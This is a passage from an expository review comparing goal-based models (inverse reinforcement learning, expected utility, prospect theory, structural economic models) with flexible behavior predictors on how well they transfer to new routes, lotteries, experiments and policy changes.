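The trip history in the last row records whether the driver has already used a road on this trip and whether the road leads back to an intersection the driver has already passed. Ratliff and colleagues took features of this kind from behavioral cloning, because a planner that tracked the last few roads would need millions of extra states. Adding them to the junction-by-junction rule lowered its log loss by 0.068. The original planner model treated each decision as independent of the earlier ones, but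 real drivers rarely drive in circles. A behavior predictor that used the trip history could therefore beat a goal model that didn't, even if the goal model represented the drivers' preferences exactly.

### Why a known destination helps every model

All these models receive the actual destination of each trip, which is usually unknown in practice until the trip ends. For a taxi driver with a passenger, reaching the destination is most of the goal, so this comparison can test only the rest of it, the driver's route preferences.

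Write $D$ for the destination. Knowing it lowers the smallest achievable log loss by

$$H(A \mid S) - H(A \mid S, D)$$

Suppose that at a fork, half the taxis are going to the airport, on the left, and half to the station, on the right, and 95% of drivers turn toward their destination. The best possible log loss for predicting the turn is 0.693 nats without the destination and 0.199 with it. If both models receive the destination and use it well, both improve by the same 0.494 nats, so the gap between their losses doesn't change. If only the goal model receives it, that model can win by up to 0.494 nats because of the extra input, which is unrelated to learning a reward.

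A predictor's performance at a new destination depends on how its input represents the destination. A table indexed by names such as "Central Station" has no entries for a station absent from the training data. The Shanghai network instead receives the shortest-path distance to the destination from the current link and from each possible next link. With these distances, a rule like "take the turn that leaves the shortest distance" works for any destination. A route-search algorithm computes the distances, so even the cloned network uses a planner's output. This probably explains why it nearly matches AIRL at new destinations once it has enough data.

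In a revised version of the study, Zhao and Liang removed the destination features from AIRL. The learned reward could not make up for the missing information, so AIRL's edit distance rose from 0.228 to 0.829, and its predicted routes often looped without reaching the destination.

Even when they are going to the same destination, drivers differ in the routes they prefer. Zhao and Liang let the network learn a short numerical description of each of the 50 drivers with the most trips, and the average log probability of the real routes improved from −4.206 to −3.869. A single reward for all drivers therefore leaves at least 0.34 nats per route unexplained, even though every model is given the destination. Some of this gap may come from habits rather than preferences, since the description can capture both.

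### Does the reward or the choice of features produce the transfer?

Soon after maximum-entropy IRL was introduced, researchers hoped that a learned reward would work in new places. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) built a model to help robots predict where people will walk and stay out of their way. They assumed that people head efficiently for a destination, and learned a cost for features of the surroundings, so the model can compute new paths after the furniture is rearranged or in a different building.

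*Transferable Pedestrian Motion Prediction Models at Intersections* (2018) gives a similar reason for doubting predictors based on velocity. At a new intersection, such a predictor applies the walking directions it learned at the old one, whatever the shape of the new streets. But this problem comes partly from how the predictor measures velocity. If it measured direction relative to the curb, its predictions would adjust to the new streets without a reward function.

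One can separate the two explanations by comparing methods that all learn a reward but use different features. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) comes close to this. Using recordings of real drivers at roundabouts, it compares four methods that learn a reward with the maximum-entropy principle. Three of them describe a trajectory by features the researchers chose: how far the speed is from the limit, forward and sideways acceleration, and jerk, which measures how abruptly the acceleration changes. If the driver has to merge with another car, two more features measure how close the cars are about to come. In the fourth method, guided cost learning, a neural network learns the reward directly from the trajectories, without hand-chosen features.

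The researchers trained on 80 trips by drivers on their own and on 150 pairs of interacting cars. They then tested on other trips from the same roundabouts and on merges with different road layouts. These are the average distances in meters between the predicted and actual trajectories:

| Method | Alone, same road | Alone, new roads | Interacting, same road | Interacting, new roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
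| Chosen features, sampled trajectories (Wu and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Chosen features, single best trajectory | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Chosen features, local approximation | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Neural reward, no chosen features | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

For drivers on their own, new roads multiplied the error of the feature-based methods by three to four and that of the neural reward by more than twelve. The neural method also gave the actual trajectories the lowest likelihood in every test. Learning a reward was therefore not enough for transfer. A reward learned from raw trajectories can easily depend on the shape of one roundabout, while a preference for braking gently and staying near the speed limit applies on any road.

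The chosen features don't fully explain the result, however. On the familiar road, the neural method's error was already about 18 times that of the best method, and Wu and colleagues think the training set may have been too small for it. Their own method also starts with more information, because it considers only smooth, collision-free trajectories that a car can physically follow and that share the real trip's start and goal. They didn't test a cloned policy with the same features, so we can't tell from the study whether the reward added anything.

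The Shanghai study has the opposite design. It gives cloning and AIRL the same features but trains them differently. With 10,000 trips, cloning transferred to new destinations almost as well as AIRL. Together, the two studies suggest that transfer depends mainly on the features, and that learning a reward mostly reduces the data needed. The camera experiments by Toyer and colleagues support this, since a better viewpoint greatly improved how well copied policies worked in new layouts. But a new destination on familiar roads is a mild change. None of these travel studies tests a cloned policy with well-chosen features against a goal model on new roads, where a planner should help most.

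### A separate cost for every road

In the largest study of this kind, how well a learned reward transfers also depends on the features. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, learned route preferences from 110 million training trips on a worldwide road network. They split two weeks of trips by date, so the test trips use the same roads as the training trips. Worldwide, the fastest route exactly matched 38.9% of car trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and the learned reward raised it to 49.6%.

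The study compares goal models only with one another. Barnes and colleagues rule out cloning for practical reasons, including its size. In a network with 1,000 road segments and three turns at the end of each, a table of rewards has 3,000 entries, while a table of action probabilities for every destination has 3 million. The company can also calculate the learned reward for each road in advance and use a fast route search, but it would have to run a policy at every step of every request. These are good reasons to prefer a reward in a navigation app, but they don't show which kind of model predicts drivers better.

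Experiments in nine metropolitan areas show how much the features matter. All four rewards below use the researchers' own planner model, which weighs many routes for the next few steps and then assumes the best one:

| Reward | Exact matches, car trips | Log loss per route |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in road features | 45.5% | 3.93 |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% | 3.59 |
| Separate adjustment for each road | 49.3% | 26.75 |
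| Neural network plus separate adjustments | 50.3% | 2.88 |

The adjustments for individual roads account for most of the improvement. By comparison, replacing this planner model with the standard maximum-entropy one lowers the best accuracy only from 50.3% to 50.1%. But an adjustment learned for one road cannot be applied to a road that was not in the training data, so most of the lead that the best-fitting reward has over other goal models on familiar roads cannot transfer to new ones. Even the region-specific models as a whole became less accurate outside their regions, which Barnes and colleagues attribute to local preferences.

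In the third row, separate adjustments made the model's most probable route correct more often but increased the log loss almost sevenfold, probably because the model was overconfident and gave some of the actual routes extremely low probabilities. A behavior predictor that picks the right route less often could still have a much better log loss.

Some of the adjustments reflect map errors rather than drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the model learned a large positive reward for that stretch, which compensated for the error. The trips also come from people using the app's navigation mode, so some apparent route preferences may be a habit of following the app's suggestions.

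### Real closures remain largely untested

In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review with a literature search up to August 2026, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) find that transport research still offers limited evidence on transfer between road networks and on responses to actual interventions, such as a toll or a closed road. They grade studies by what the test data can support. Held-out trips measure how well a model predicts the same population on the same network. Testing whether a model has recovered people's preferences requires an intervention or simulated data with known preferences. They also warn that a flexible reward can absorb measurement errors and the effects of options that were unavailable to the traveler.

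Zhao and Liang simulated a road closure by deleting one link from the Shanghai network, recalculating the distances and having the already trained models predict new routes. Cloning can be tested this way because its inputs change with the map. AIRL's new routes looked sensible, but there were no records of taxis driving while that link was closed, so none of the models could be scored.

Records from before and after a real road closure would test both kinds of model, though congestion would complicate the result. When a main road closes, many drivers choose the same detour, which slows it down and makes it less attractive. A goal model with the right preferences but the old travel times would predict too many cars on the detour. Tran and colleagues point out that predicting the response then also requires a model of how travelers affect one another. A behavior predictor trained on a few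 days of traffic after the closure might well beat the goal model, even if the goal model's candidate set included the drivers' actual goals.

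## Choice experiments: the same models tested within and across groups of subjects

Lottery experiments avoid the congestion problem because one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else's. Many research teams have asked different groups of people the same kind of question. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses data from these experiments to compare goal models with behavior predictors, first within groups and then across them. A different kind of model wins each test, and the paper's follow-up tests largely explain why.

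### What is a lottery worth?

Each question describes a lottery with two possible prizes, such as a 50% chance of $10 and otherwise nothing. The subject gives a *certainty equivalent*, the sure payment they value as much as the lottery. Since this lottery pays $5 on average, a subject who answers $3 dislikes risk.

The answers come from 44 subject pools in 14 earlier papers. One paper supplied 30 of the pools by asking people in 30 countries about nearly the same lotteries. The other pools vary a lot, from 61 people in Israel who valued a single lottery to 153 people in China who valued 56. The smallest pool has 72 answers and the largest has 8,906.

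Every model receives the same three numbers, which are the two prizes $z_1$ and $z_2$ (in dollars, with $z_1$ the larger in size) and the probability $p$ of winning $z_1$. It then predicts the certainty equivalent $y$. Two of the models are goal models. *Expected utility* assumes that people want the highest average utility and that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. For prizes of zero or more and $\eta$ below 1, the version in the study reduces to

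$$y = \big(p\,z_1^{\,1-\eta} + (1-p)\,z_2^{\,1-\eta}\big)^{1/(1-\eta)}$$

With $\eta = 0$, the prediction is the average payout. A larger $\eta$ means a stronger dislike of risk.

*Cumulative prospect theory* has separate curves for gains and losses, and it allows people to misjudge probabilities:

$$v(y) = w(p)\,v(z_1) + \big(1-w(p)\big)\,v(z_2), \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^\gamma}{\delta p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma}$$

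Here $v(z)$ is $z^\alpha$ for gains and $-(-z)^\beta$ for losses. With $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, a 5% chance counts as about 15% and a 95% chance as about 85%. One can read $v$ as the goal (what people want from money) and $w$ as part of the planner model (how they misjudge the odds when pursuing it).

The two behavior predictors are standard machine learning methods, and neither assumes that people want money. A *random forest* averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize exceeds $20, and predicts the average training answer in each group. *Kernel regression* bases its prediction on the training lotteries most similar to the new one, and a lottery's influence falls quickly as it becomes less similar.

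Andrews and colleagues score the models by root-mean-squared error in dollars, not by log loss.

### A narrow win within each pool

To test the models within pools, the researchers divided each pool's answers at random into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. This in-distribution split is usually easy because many people in a pool valued the same lottery, so a flexible method can learn the average answer to each question.

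The random forest and kernel regression each had a lower error than both goal models in 38 of the 44 pools, but the margin was small. On average, the error was 1.06 times the forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility.

Restricted versions of prospect theory show where expected utility falls short. A version with curved utility for gains and losses but no misjudged probabilities scored 1.22, no better than expected utility. A version that assumes people value every dollar equally, with $\gamma$ as its only free parameter, scored 1.12. Most of expected utility's deficit therefore seems to come from how people treat probabilities. On the reading above, that is a fault in the planner model, and adding new goals would not address it.

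The completeness measure of Fudenberg and colleagues helps assess how much is still missing from models such as prospect theory. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, a review of machine learning and economic theory, Liang (2025) points out that if a model is already nearly complete, a new formula with the same inputs can't help much. For example, if people value the same lottery differently depending on how it is worded, no formula based only on prizes and probabilities can predict the difference.

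When there are too few data for a lookup table, a flexible algorithm can serve as a proxy for the best possible predictor. Several studies that make this comparison have found economic models nearly complete, including models of lotteries with two or three outcomes and of average cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. More data might still let the algorithms outperform these models. In the 44 pools, the 6% deficit leaves prospect theory little room to improve using these three inputs.

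### Three measures of transfer

A flexible method and a goal model can have almost the same error in one pool and still make very different predictions elsewhere. To find out, Andrews and colleagues trained each model on one pool and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of different pools. Write $e(f_A, B)$ for the error on pool $B$ of a model $f$ trained on pool $A$. The measures, under the names they had in the 2023 version of *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, are:

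- **Transfer error**, $e(f_A, B)$, is the error in dollars.
- **Normalized transfer error**, $e(f_A, B) \,/\, \min_m e(f^m_B, B)$, divides this by the lowest error that any of the study's models reaches when trained on pool $B$ itself. The 2025 version renames it "transfer shortfall".
- **Transfer deterioration**, $e(f_A, B) \,/\, e(f_B, B)$, divides it by the error of the same model when trained on pool $B$.

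The normalized measure is useful because some pools are harder to predict than others, either because their prizes are larger or because people in them disagree more. Its denominator works much like a reference predictor, except that it comes from a model scored on the same answers it was trained on. This makes the denominator somewhat too low, so every transferred model looks a little worse than it is. Deterioration instead indicates how much a researcher would gain by collecting data from the new pool and retraining. A model that is equally bad everywhere would have low deterioration and high transfer error.

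The last three columns give the 5th and 95th percentiles over all pairs of pools.

| Model | Error within a pool (forest = 1) | Transfer error, dollars | Normalized transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 1 | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
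| Kernel regression | about 1 | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

All four models transfer almost perfectly at their best, but in bad cases the flexible methods' errors are about twice as large as the other models' in dollars and more than twice as large on the normalized measure. Expected utility, the worst model within pools, has the lowest upper limits on both ratios. The forest's last two intervals are identical, presumably because the forest nearly always has the lowest error when trained on the target pool.

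The forest beat prospect theory in 38 of 44 pools when training and test data came from the same pool, but in only about 35% of pairs of pools when they came from different ones. The forest sometimes lost heavily, with an error 32.8 times prospect theory's in the worst pair, while prospect theory was rarely much worse than the forest.

The percentiles can also serve as forecasts for a pool that nobody has studied yet. Suppose that there are $n$ observed pools, that researchers train on $r$ of them, and that the new pool comes from the same source as the others. The interval between the $(1-\tau)$ and $\tau$ percentiles then contains the new transfer error with a probability of at least

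$$(2\tau - 1)\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}$$

For $n = 44$, $r = 1$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this is 0.9 × 43/45, or 86%. The 2023 version proved a weaker guarantee of 81% for the same intervals. The assumption about the source is strong, since researchers do not choose their subjects at random from all of humanity. So Andrews and colleagues also let new pools differ systematically from the observed ones. For every limit they placed on this difference, prospect theory's worst-case error was lower than the forest's at every percentile from the 50th up.

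### New people or new lotteries?

A new subject pool usually means new lotteries as well as new people. The obvious explanation for the reversal is that flexible methods overfit to the people in the training data. For example, a random forest might learn that subjects in one country like prizes containing the digit 8, which would improve its predictions for other subjects there and worsen them everywhere else.

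The 30-country study can be used to test this because people in 29 of its pools valued the same 28 lotteries, and people in the remaining pool valued 24 of them. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis on these 30 pools alone, the goal models and the flexible methods had indistinguishable intervals for transfer error. The models still differed somewhat on the other two measures, but much less than before. If the forest had been learning quirks of the training subjects, it should have done worse here too.

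A short calculation shows why new people need not favor either kind of model. For a lottery $x$, let $\mu_A(x)$ and $\mu_B(x)$ be the average answers in the training and test pools, and let $\sigma_B^2(x)$ be the variance of answers in the test pool. With enough data, a model that can fit the training pool learns to predict $\mu_A(x)$. Its expected squared error on the test pool is then

$$\sigma_B^2(x) + \big(\mu_A(x) - \mu_B(x)\big)^2$$

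This expression does not depend on whether the model learned $\mu_A(x)$ as a utility function or as a memorized number. The same argument applies to log loss. Under a pure conditional shift, two models that give the same probabilities in training have the same test loss, so the predictive gap between them stays at zero.

Andrews and colleagues illustrate both kinds of change with three imaginary pools, each with only one lottery:

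| Pool | Lottery | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% chance of $10, otherwise $0 | $3 |
| 2 | 50% chance of $10, otherwise $0 | $4 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $20, otherwise $10 | $11 |

They train expected utility and a decision tree on pool 1. Both fit it perfectly. Expected utility does so by setting the dislike of risk to $\eta \approx 0.42$, and the tree by predicting $3 for every lottery. In pool 2, where the people differ but the lottery is the same, both predict $3 and have a squared error of 1. In pool 3, expected utility predicts $10.87, with a squared error of about 0.02. The tree still predicts $3, less than the lottery's smallest prize, and has a squared error of 64. (The paper gives $\eta \approx 0.64$ and a prediction of $10.80. In its own formula, that $\eta$ implies a value of $1.46 for the first lottery, but the correction makes no difference to the argument.)

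The tree fails because nothing leads it to connect the answer to the prizes. Kernel regression has a related problem. With the study's settings, if the prizes enter the formula in dollars, a training lottery whose larger prize differs by $5 from that of the lottery being predicted gets a similarity of at most $e^{-25/3}$, or about 0.0002. The prediction for a lottery with prizes far from all the training prizes would therefore be close to zero, however large those prizes were. The researchers used default settings because tuning the methods on other answers from the training pool made transfer worse.

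They then kept the people the same and changed only the lotteries. They pooled the answers from all 30 countries and treated each of the 24 lotteries that everyone had valued as a separate domain, so a model trained on one lottery had to predict another. The goal models won by a larger margin than in the main analysis. This test is almost too hard for the forest, which can only predict a constant when trained on one lottery. But the goal models also transferred better when the training data contained three or five lotteries.

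The reversal comes from the predictor's extrapolation error under covariate shift. Greater flexibility alone doesn't explain it, because prospect theory, despite having only four parameters, can approximate many of the possible relationships between two-prize lotteries and average answers, as Andrews and colleagues point out. The goal models have an advantage because a parameter estimated from one lottery also determines their predictions for every other.

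### How much depends on a few pools

If new lotteries cause the forest's errors, it should be possible to predict where it will fail from the lotteries alone. Andrews and colleagues tested this by predicting the ratio of the forest's transfer error to prospect theory's from summary statistics of the lotteries, such as the average prize and the range of probabilities, without using anyone's answers. Guessing the same ratio for every pair of pools gave a mean squared error of 2.57. Using statistics on both the training and the test lotteries reduced it to 0.76. Statistics on the training lotteries alone gave 0.98, while those on the test lotteries alone barely helped, at 2.52. The forest's error relative to prospect theory's therefore depends mostly on how much of the range of possible lotteries the training data cover.

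The most informative single predictor of the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's was whether the larger prize varied in the training pool. In three pools it didn't. For the 129 pairs that used one of these pools for training, the best prediction of the ratio was 5.47. For the other 1,763 pairs, it was 1.43.

This makes the headline figure of 6.42 less impressive. Those 129 pairs are 6.8% of the total, and the 95th percentile depends on the worst 5%, so three training pools with unvarying prizes could account for most of the forest's upper tail. A researcher who wanted to predict answers about many prizes would be unlikely to train a forest on data with only one pair of prizes.

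The 30 countries bias the result in the other direction. They supply 870 of the 1,892 pairs (46%), and the lotteries in those pairs are nearly the same, so neither kind of model has an advantage. If the forest and prospect theory have equal error there, the forest's error in the remaining 893 ordinary pairs must average about 1.85 times prospect theory's to produce the overall figure of 1.43. So the reversal probably doesn't depend on the three extreme pools, even if its reported size does. The reversal also holds when the researchers treat each of the 14 papers as a single domain, which removes the extra weight of the 30-country study.

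*Computational Methods in Economics* (Wu, 2026), a dissertation by one of the paper's co-authors, includes the study as a chapter. This most recent account is more cautious and describes the evidence as "suggestive", which seems about right for a comparison of two economic theories and two off-the-shelf algorithms on one kind of question.

Better inputs might also close part of the gap. Suppose the decision tree predicted where the certainty equivalent lies between the two prizes instead of predicting it in dollars. In pool 1, $3 is 30% of the way from $0 to $10. The same rule gives $13 in pool 3, with a squared error of 4 instead of 64. The tree still has no goal, but this description of the problem assumes that an answer should lie between the prizes. Similarly, in the travel studies, distance to the destination helped a cloned policy on trips to new places. In such hybrids, economic theory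 supplies the inputs to a flexible algorithm. Andrews and colleagues leave them for future work.

### Does broader training remove the reversal?

Training on three pools at a time instead of one narrowed the difference between the flexible methods and the goal models. The forest's interval for transfer error shrank considerably, but the flexible methods still had higher upper limits than prospect theory on all three measures. Part of the improvement may come from better settings, because with several training pools the researchers could tune each algorithm by testing how well it transferred from some of those pools to another.

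Centaur takes the same idea much further. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts cover more than 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. Centaur reads the instructions and a participant's earlier responses as ordinary text, then assigns a probability to each possible next response. It is a behavior predictor, scored by log loss.

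The main test used new participants in the experiments that Centaur had trained on. Centaur's average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for established cognitive models of the same tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. Those models include prospect theory and other goal models, and models of learning and memory. Because the experiments were the same, this test is closer to the one within lottery pools, which the flexible methods also won, than to the one across 30 countries, where neither kind of model had a clear advantage.

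Binz and colleagues then changed the situations, in three ways:

- **A new cover story.** In the training data, participants traveled by spaceship in search of treasure. In the test, they flew on magic carpets, but the task had the same underlying structure.
- **A new structure.** Centaur had trained on gambling tasks with two options and now had to predict choices among three.
- **A new domain.** Participants answered logical reasoning questions, a kind of task that was not in the training experiments.

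Centaur predicted behavior better than a cognitive model in the first two tests, and better than the original Llama in all three. So the flexible model kept its lead in new situations.

These situations may be less new to Centaur than they sound, however. Unlike a random forest, Llama was already trained on a large part of the internet, which mentions magic carpets even though the transcripts don't, and which probably includes descriptions of classic psychology experiments and their results. A choice among three options also closely resembles the many two-option tasks in Centaur's training data.

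Critics have tested Centaur further from its training data. In *Centaur: A Model without a Theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) gave it a memory task in which people can usually repeat about seven digits, and Centaur repeated as many as 256. It would also produce reaction times of one millisecond, which no human could achieve. A simple model with a limited memory would predict failure on a list of 256 digits even if its data contained only short lists, because the limit is part of the model. The structured model therefore has the advantage here, as it did with lotteries outside the training range. However, these tests demonstrate particular failures and don't compare log loss over many new tasks.

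In one condition of *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the task description with an instruction always to choose the same letter. People given that instruction would presumably follow it, but in some tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the cognitive models did. It could do this because the transcript still contained each participant's earlier responses, and people's choices tend to follow patterns. Such patterns can greatly improve a model's predictions for held-out participants even if it ignores the instructions, but that improvement would disappear if the instructions changed what people did.

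A suggestion by Andrews and colleagues helps reconcile these results. If every domain contained just one lottery, a flexible algorithm might need about as many domains to transfer well as it normally needs observations to predict well. On that view, the relevant sample size for transfer is closer to Centaur's 160 experiments than to its 10 million choices. Each added experiment makes more test situations familiar, so the reversal should occur further from the training data, as the memory task suggests, but there is no reason to expect it to vanish. A stricter test would withhold a whole family of experiments, such as every gambling task, and compare Centaur's log loss there with that of a goal model fitted to other kinds of choice. Even then, Centaur would retain whatever Llama had learned about gambling in pretraining.

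## Forecasting behavior after the rules change

Governments ask economists to forecast the effects of untried policies, so economists have long argued about which held-out data would justify trusting such a forecast.

An in-distribution split may not be enough when the rules change. In what is now called the *Lucas critique*, Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical rule fitted to past behavior can fail when policy changes, because people change their plans. If a state limits welfare to two years per lifetime, a rule fitted to old records predicts that eligible mothers will apply as often as before. But a mother who looks ahead may manage without welfare this year to save her eligibility for a worse year, so applications can fall long before anyone reaches the limit. Testing the rule on held-out records from before the reform can't reveal this error.

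A goal model can forecast the change if it represents the mother's aims correctly and computes her best plan under the new limit. This also requires assuming that the model's basic parameters stay the same when the policy changes, which Todd and Wolpin (2023) call structural invariance in *The Best of Both Worlds*. The assumption fails if the reform makes people more ashamed of claiming welfare, because their reward then changes as well.

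### Holding out Texas

*Exploring the Usefulness of a Non-Random Holdout Sample for Model Validation* (Keane and Wolpin, 2005) tested a goal model on a state with unusually low welfare benefits. The model describes a young woman who decides every six months whether to study, work, marry, become pregnant or claim welfare. She chooses among up to 36 combinations of these choices by comparing their expected lifetime utility, including effects on her later wages and marriage prospects. She also forecasts future benefits based on how her state has changed them.

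The data came from a survey of women aged 14 to 21 at the start of 1979. Keane and Wolpin fitted the model to data from California, Michigan, New York, North Carolina and Ohio, and held out Texas. Between 1967 and 1990, a mother with one child and no earnings could receive an average of $377 a month in Texas and $480 to $654 in the other five states. In the published version, Keane and Wolpin (2007) call the Texas data a *nonrandom holdout sample*, one that differs from the training data in the policy whose effects the model has to forecast.

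The behavior predictors are four multinomial logits. Each assigns a probability to every combination of choices, based on the woman's circumstances, such as her age, schooling, children and current benefits. Unlike the logits in the route studies, they don't represent a destination or a plan. Two use a single benefit figure, and two use five figures that describe the whole benefit schedule. In each pair, one logit has a separate adjustment for every state, and the other uses the state's long-run average benefits.

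Keane and Wolpin scored predictions of the share of women making each choice at each age, not predictions of individual choices. The table averages the root-mean-squared errors, in percentage points, over four choices (welfare, work, pregnancy and school) and three groups (white, Black and Hispanic women).

| Model | Five training states | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Logit, one benefit figure, state adjustments | 3.4 | 3.5 |
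| Logit, one benefit figure, long-run average | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Logit, five benefit figures, state adjustments | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Logit, five benefit figures, long-run averages | 3.4 | 42.5 |

The planning model fits the training states slightly better on average, although Keane and Wolpin see no clear winner there. On Texas it loses to three of the four logits. This is the opposite of the pattern in the lottery experiments, where the goal models did better on new lotteries. (The first column measures fit to the training data, so it doesn't give a predictive gap on an in-distribution split.)

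The fourth logit's welfare predictions were off by more than 80 percentage points in every group. Nothing in the training states had indicated this problem, and a standard significance test had supported including the extra benefit figures. Five long-run averages are enough to reproduce any pattern of differences among five states, so the logit could fit those states well without learning how benefits affect behavior.

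For the two best logits, Keane and Wolpin estimated the Texas adjustment from Texas data and kept everything else in the model fixed. The forecasts from these logits therefore already reflected average behavior in Texas, much as a reference predictor's would. The logit with one benefit figure and a long-run average is a fairer comparison, and it beat the planning model only narrowly.

### A forecast that no data could check

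Next, Keane and Wolpin used the models to predict what would happen if the five training states adopted Texas's benefits. No state had done this, so they judged the answers by three expectations. Fewer women should claim welfare. More should work, but the increase should not exceed the fall in welfare. Schooling should not decline, because education is worth more to someone who expects to work. These are the predictions for white women:

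| Model | On welfare, ages 26 to 29 | Working, ages 26 to 29 | Years of schooling by 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, one benefit figure, state adjustments | 4.5% → 17.1% | 78.7% → 48.7% | 13.03 → 12.93 |
| Logit, one benefit figure, long-run average | 4.5% → 0.7% | 77.9% → 90.1% | 12.97 → 12.68 |
| Planning model | 7.1% → 5.8% | 69.7% → 71.1% | 13.08 → 13.09 |

The logit with state adjustments, one of the two best models on Texas, predicts that cutting benefits would almost quadruple the number of women on welfare. Its adjustments absorb the lasting differences between states, so its estimate of the effect of benefits comes only from changes over time. Keane and Wolpin suggest that recessions may have both put more people on welfare and led states to cut benefits, so that benefits were low when demand was high. The resulting error could easily go unnoticed in the Texas test, since the Texas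 adjustment could compensate for it.

Keane and Wolpin concluded that none of the logits was reliable for forecasting policy and that their confidence in the planning model should rise. The second conclusion is harder to accept. They credit the planning model's economic assumptions with keeping its predictions reasonable, but their three expectations come from much the same economics, and a model can meet them without being right about how many women would respond. The planning model also doesn't meet them everywhere. For Black women in their late twenties, it predicts that work would rise by 4.0 percentage points and welfare would fall by only 3.6.

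Results for the same group show why a test on a held-out state is hard to interpret. In the data, 21.6% of these women received welfare in the training states and 7.3% in Texas. The planning model predicted 17.7% for Texas. Switching the training states to Texas's benefits in the model, with nothing else changed, lowered predicted welfare receipt only from 27.9% to 24.3%. The Texas data alone can't show whether the model greatly underestimates the effect of benefits or women in Texas differed in other ways, which would be a conditional shift.

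### Car makers after a fuel-price shock

Comparing the same market before and after a sudden change avoids some of the differences between places. In an early example, Daniel McFadden forecast demand for the San Francisco area's new rail system before it opened and later compared his forecast with actual use. A study by Raval and colleagues, cited in Xu, Silva-Risso and Wilbur's *Dynamic Quality Ladder Model Predictions in Nonrandom Holdout Samples* (2017), used hospital closures after natural disasters to compare models of how patients choose a hospital, and found that no model was best in every case.

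Xu and colleagues themselves used the 2008 rise in US gasoline prices to more than $4 a gallon. The agents in their study are car makers, four in each of three markets. Their goal model is a *dynamic quality ladder*, in which each maker's product stands on one of several levels of perceived quality. Every year, a maker chooses an investment $x$ that moves its product up one level with probability

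$$\frac{\rho x}{1+\rho x}$$

where $\rho$ measures how effective investment is. If $\rho x$ is 1, the chance is 50%, and tripling the investment raises it to 75%. A shock common to all makers may also move every product down one level. Each maker invests and sets prices to maximize its discounted future profits, given that its rivals do the same. To forecast the years after 2007, the researchers kept the estimated parameters, raised the cost of fuel and solved the game again.

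The behavior predictor is a *vector autoregression*. It predicts each product's quality next year as a weighted sum of all four products' quality this year, and it does not model profits or planning. The table shows the goal model's average error in predicting market shares, divided by the autoregression's. Values below 1 mean the goal model is more accurate.

| Market | Change in sales, 2008 | Fit to data through 2007 | One-year forecasts, 2008–2011 | Forecasts from 2007 for 2009–2011 |
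|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact cars | −1% | 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Midsize cars | −11% | 1.5 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Full-size pickups | −20% | 2.0 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

The autoregression fits the training years better in all three markets and wins every forecast for compact cars. For midsize cars, the goal model wins after the price shock. For pickups, the result depends on how far ahead the forecast is. The results for perceived quality are similar, except that the autoregression wins all the one-year forecasts for pickups.

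The one-year forecasts are an easier test of the Lucas critique than they seem, because the autoregression's forecast for 2010 starts from 2009 data, which already include the makers' first responses to expensive fuel. Forecasts made entirely from 2007 data lack that information, and the goal model does best on pickups in those forecasts.

Xu and colleagues suggest, on what they call limited evidence, that the goal model does better where the shock was larger. In a separate analysis of sales in ten cities, they estimated the effect of gas prices at −0.65 for pickups, −0.10 for midsize cars and −0.07 for compacts. But the last two estimates, each with a standard error of 0.03, are too close to tell apart, and the model that forecast better in one of those markets did worse in the other.

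Sampling error may explain part of the difference. The autoregression had 33 years of training data for compact cars but only 24 for the other markets. For midsize cars, none of its 16 coefficients was statistically distinguishable from zero, so it may have lost because it had learned little, and might have lost even without a price shock. Pickups are better evidence for the goal model, because the autoregression had found clear patterns in that market and still lost badly over several years. Repeating the comparison at a date without a shock would help separate the effect of sampling error from that of the shock.

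### Randomized trials as held-out data

In a randomized trial, researchers can change the rules while keeping the people comparable. They fit a model to the control group alone, use it to forecast the treatment group's behavior, and compare the forecast with what that group did. According to Todd and Wolpin, David Wise first did this in 1985 with a trial of housing subsidies. Random assignment gives both groups the same distribution of unrecorded traits, which was not assured in the Texas case. Todd and Wolpin therefore argue that if the forecast fails, the model is at fault.

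The best-known example uses a Mexican program that paid families if their children attended school. The government assigned villages to the program at random. *The Structural Estimation of Behavioral Models* (Keane, Todd and Wolpin, 2011) describes how Todd and Wolpin used only the control villages to fit a model of parents' decisions about schooling, child labor and having children. They then checked how well the model forecast behavior in the villages with the subsidy.

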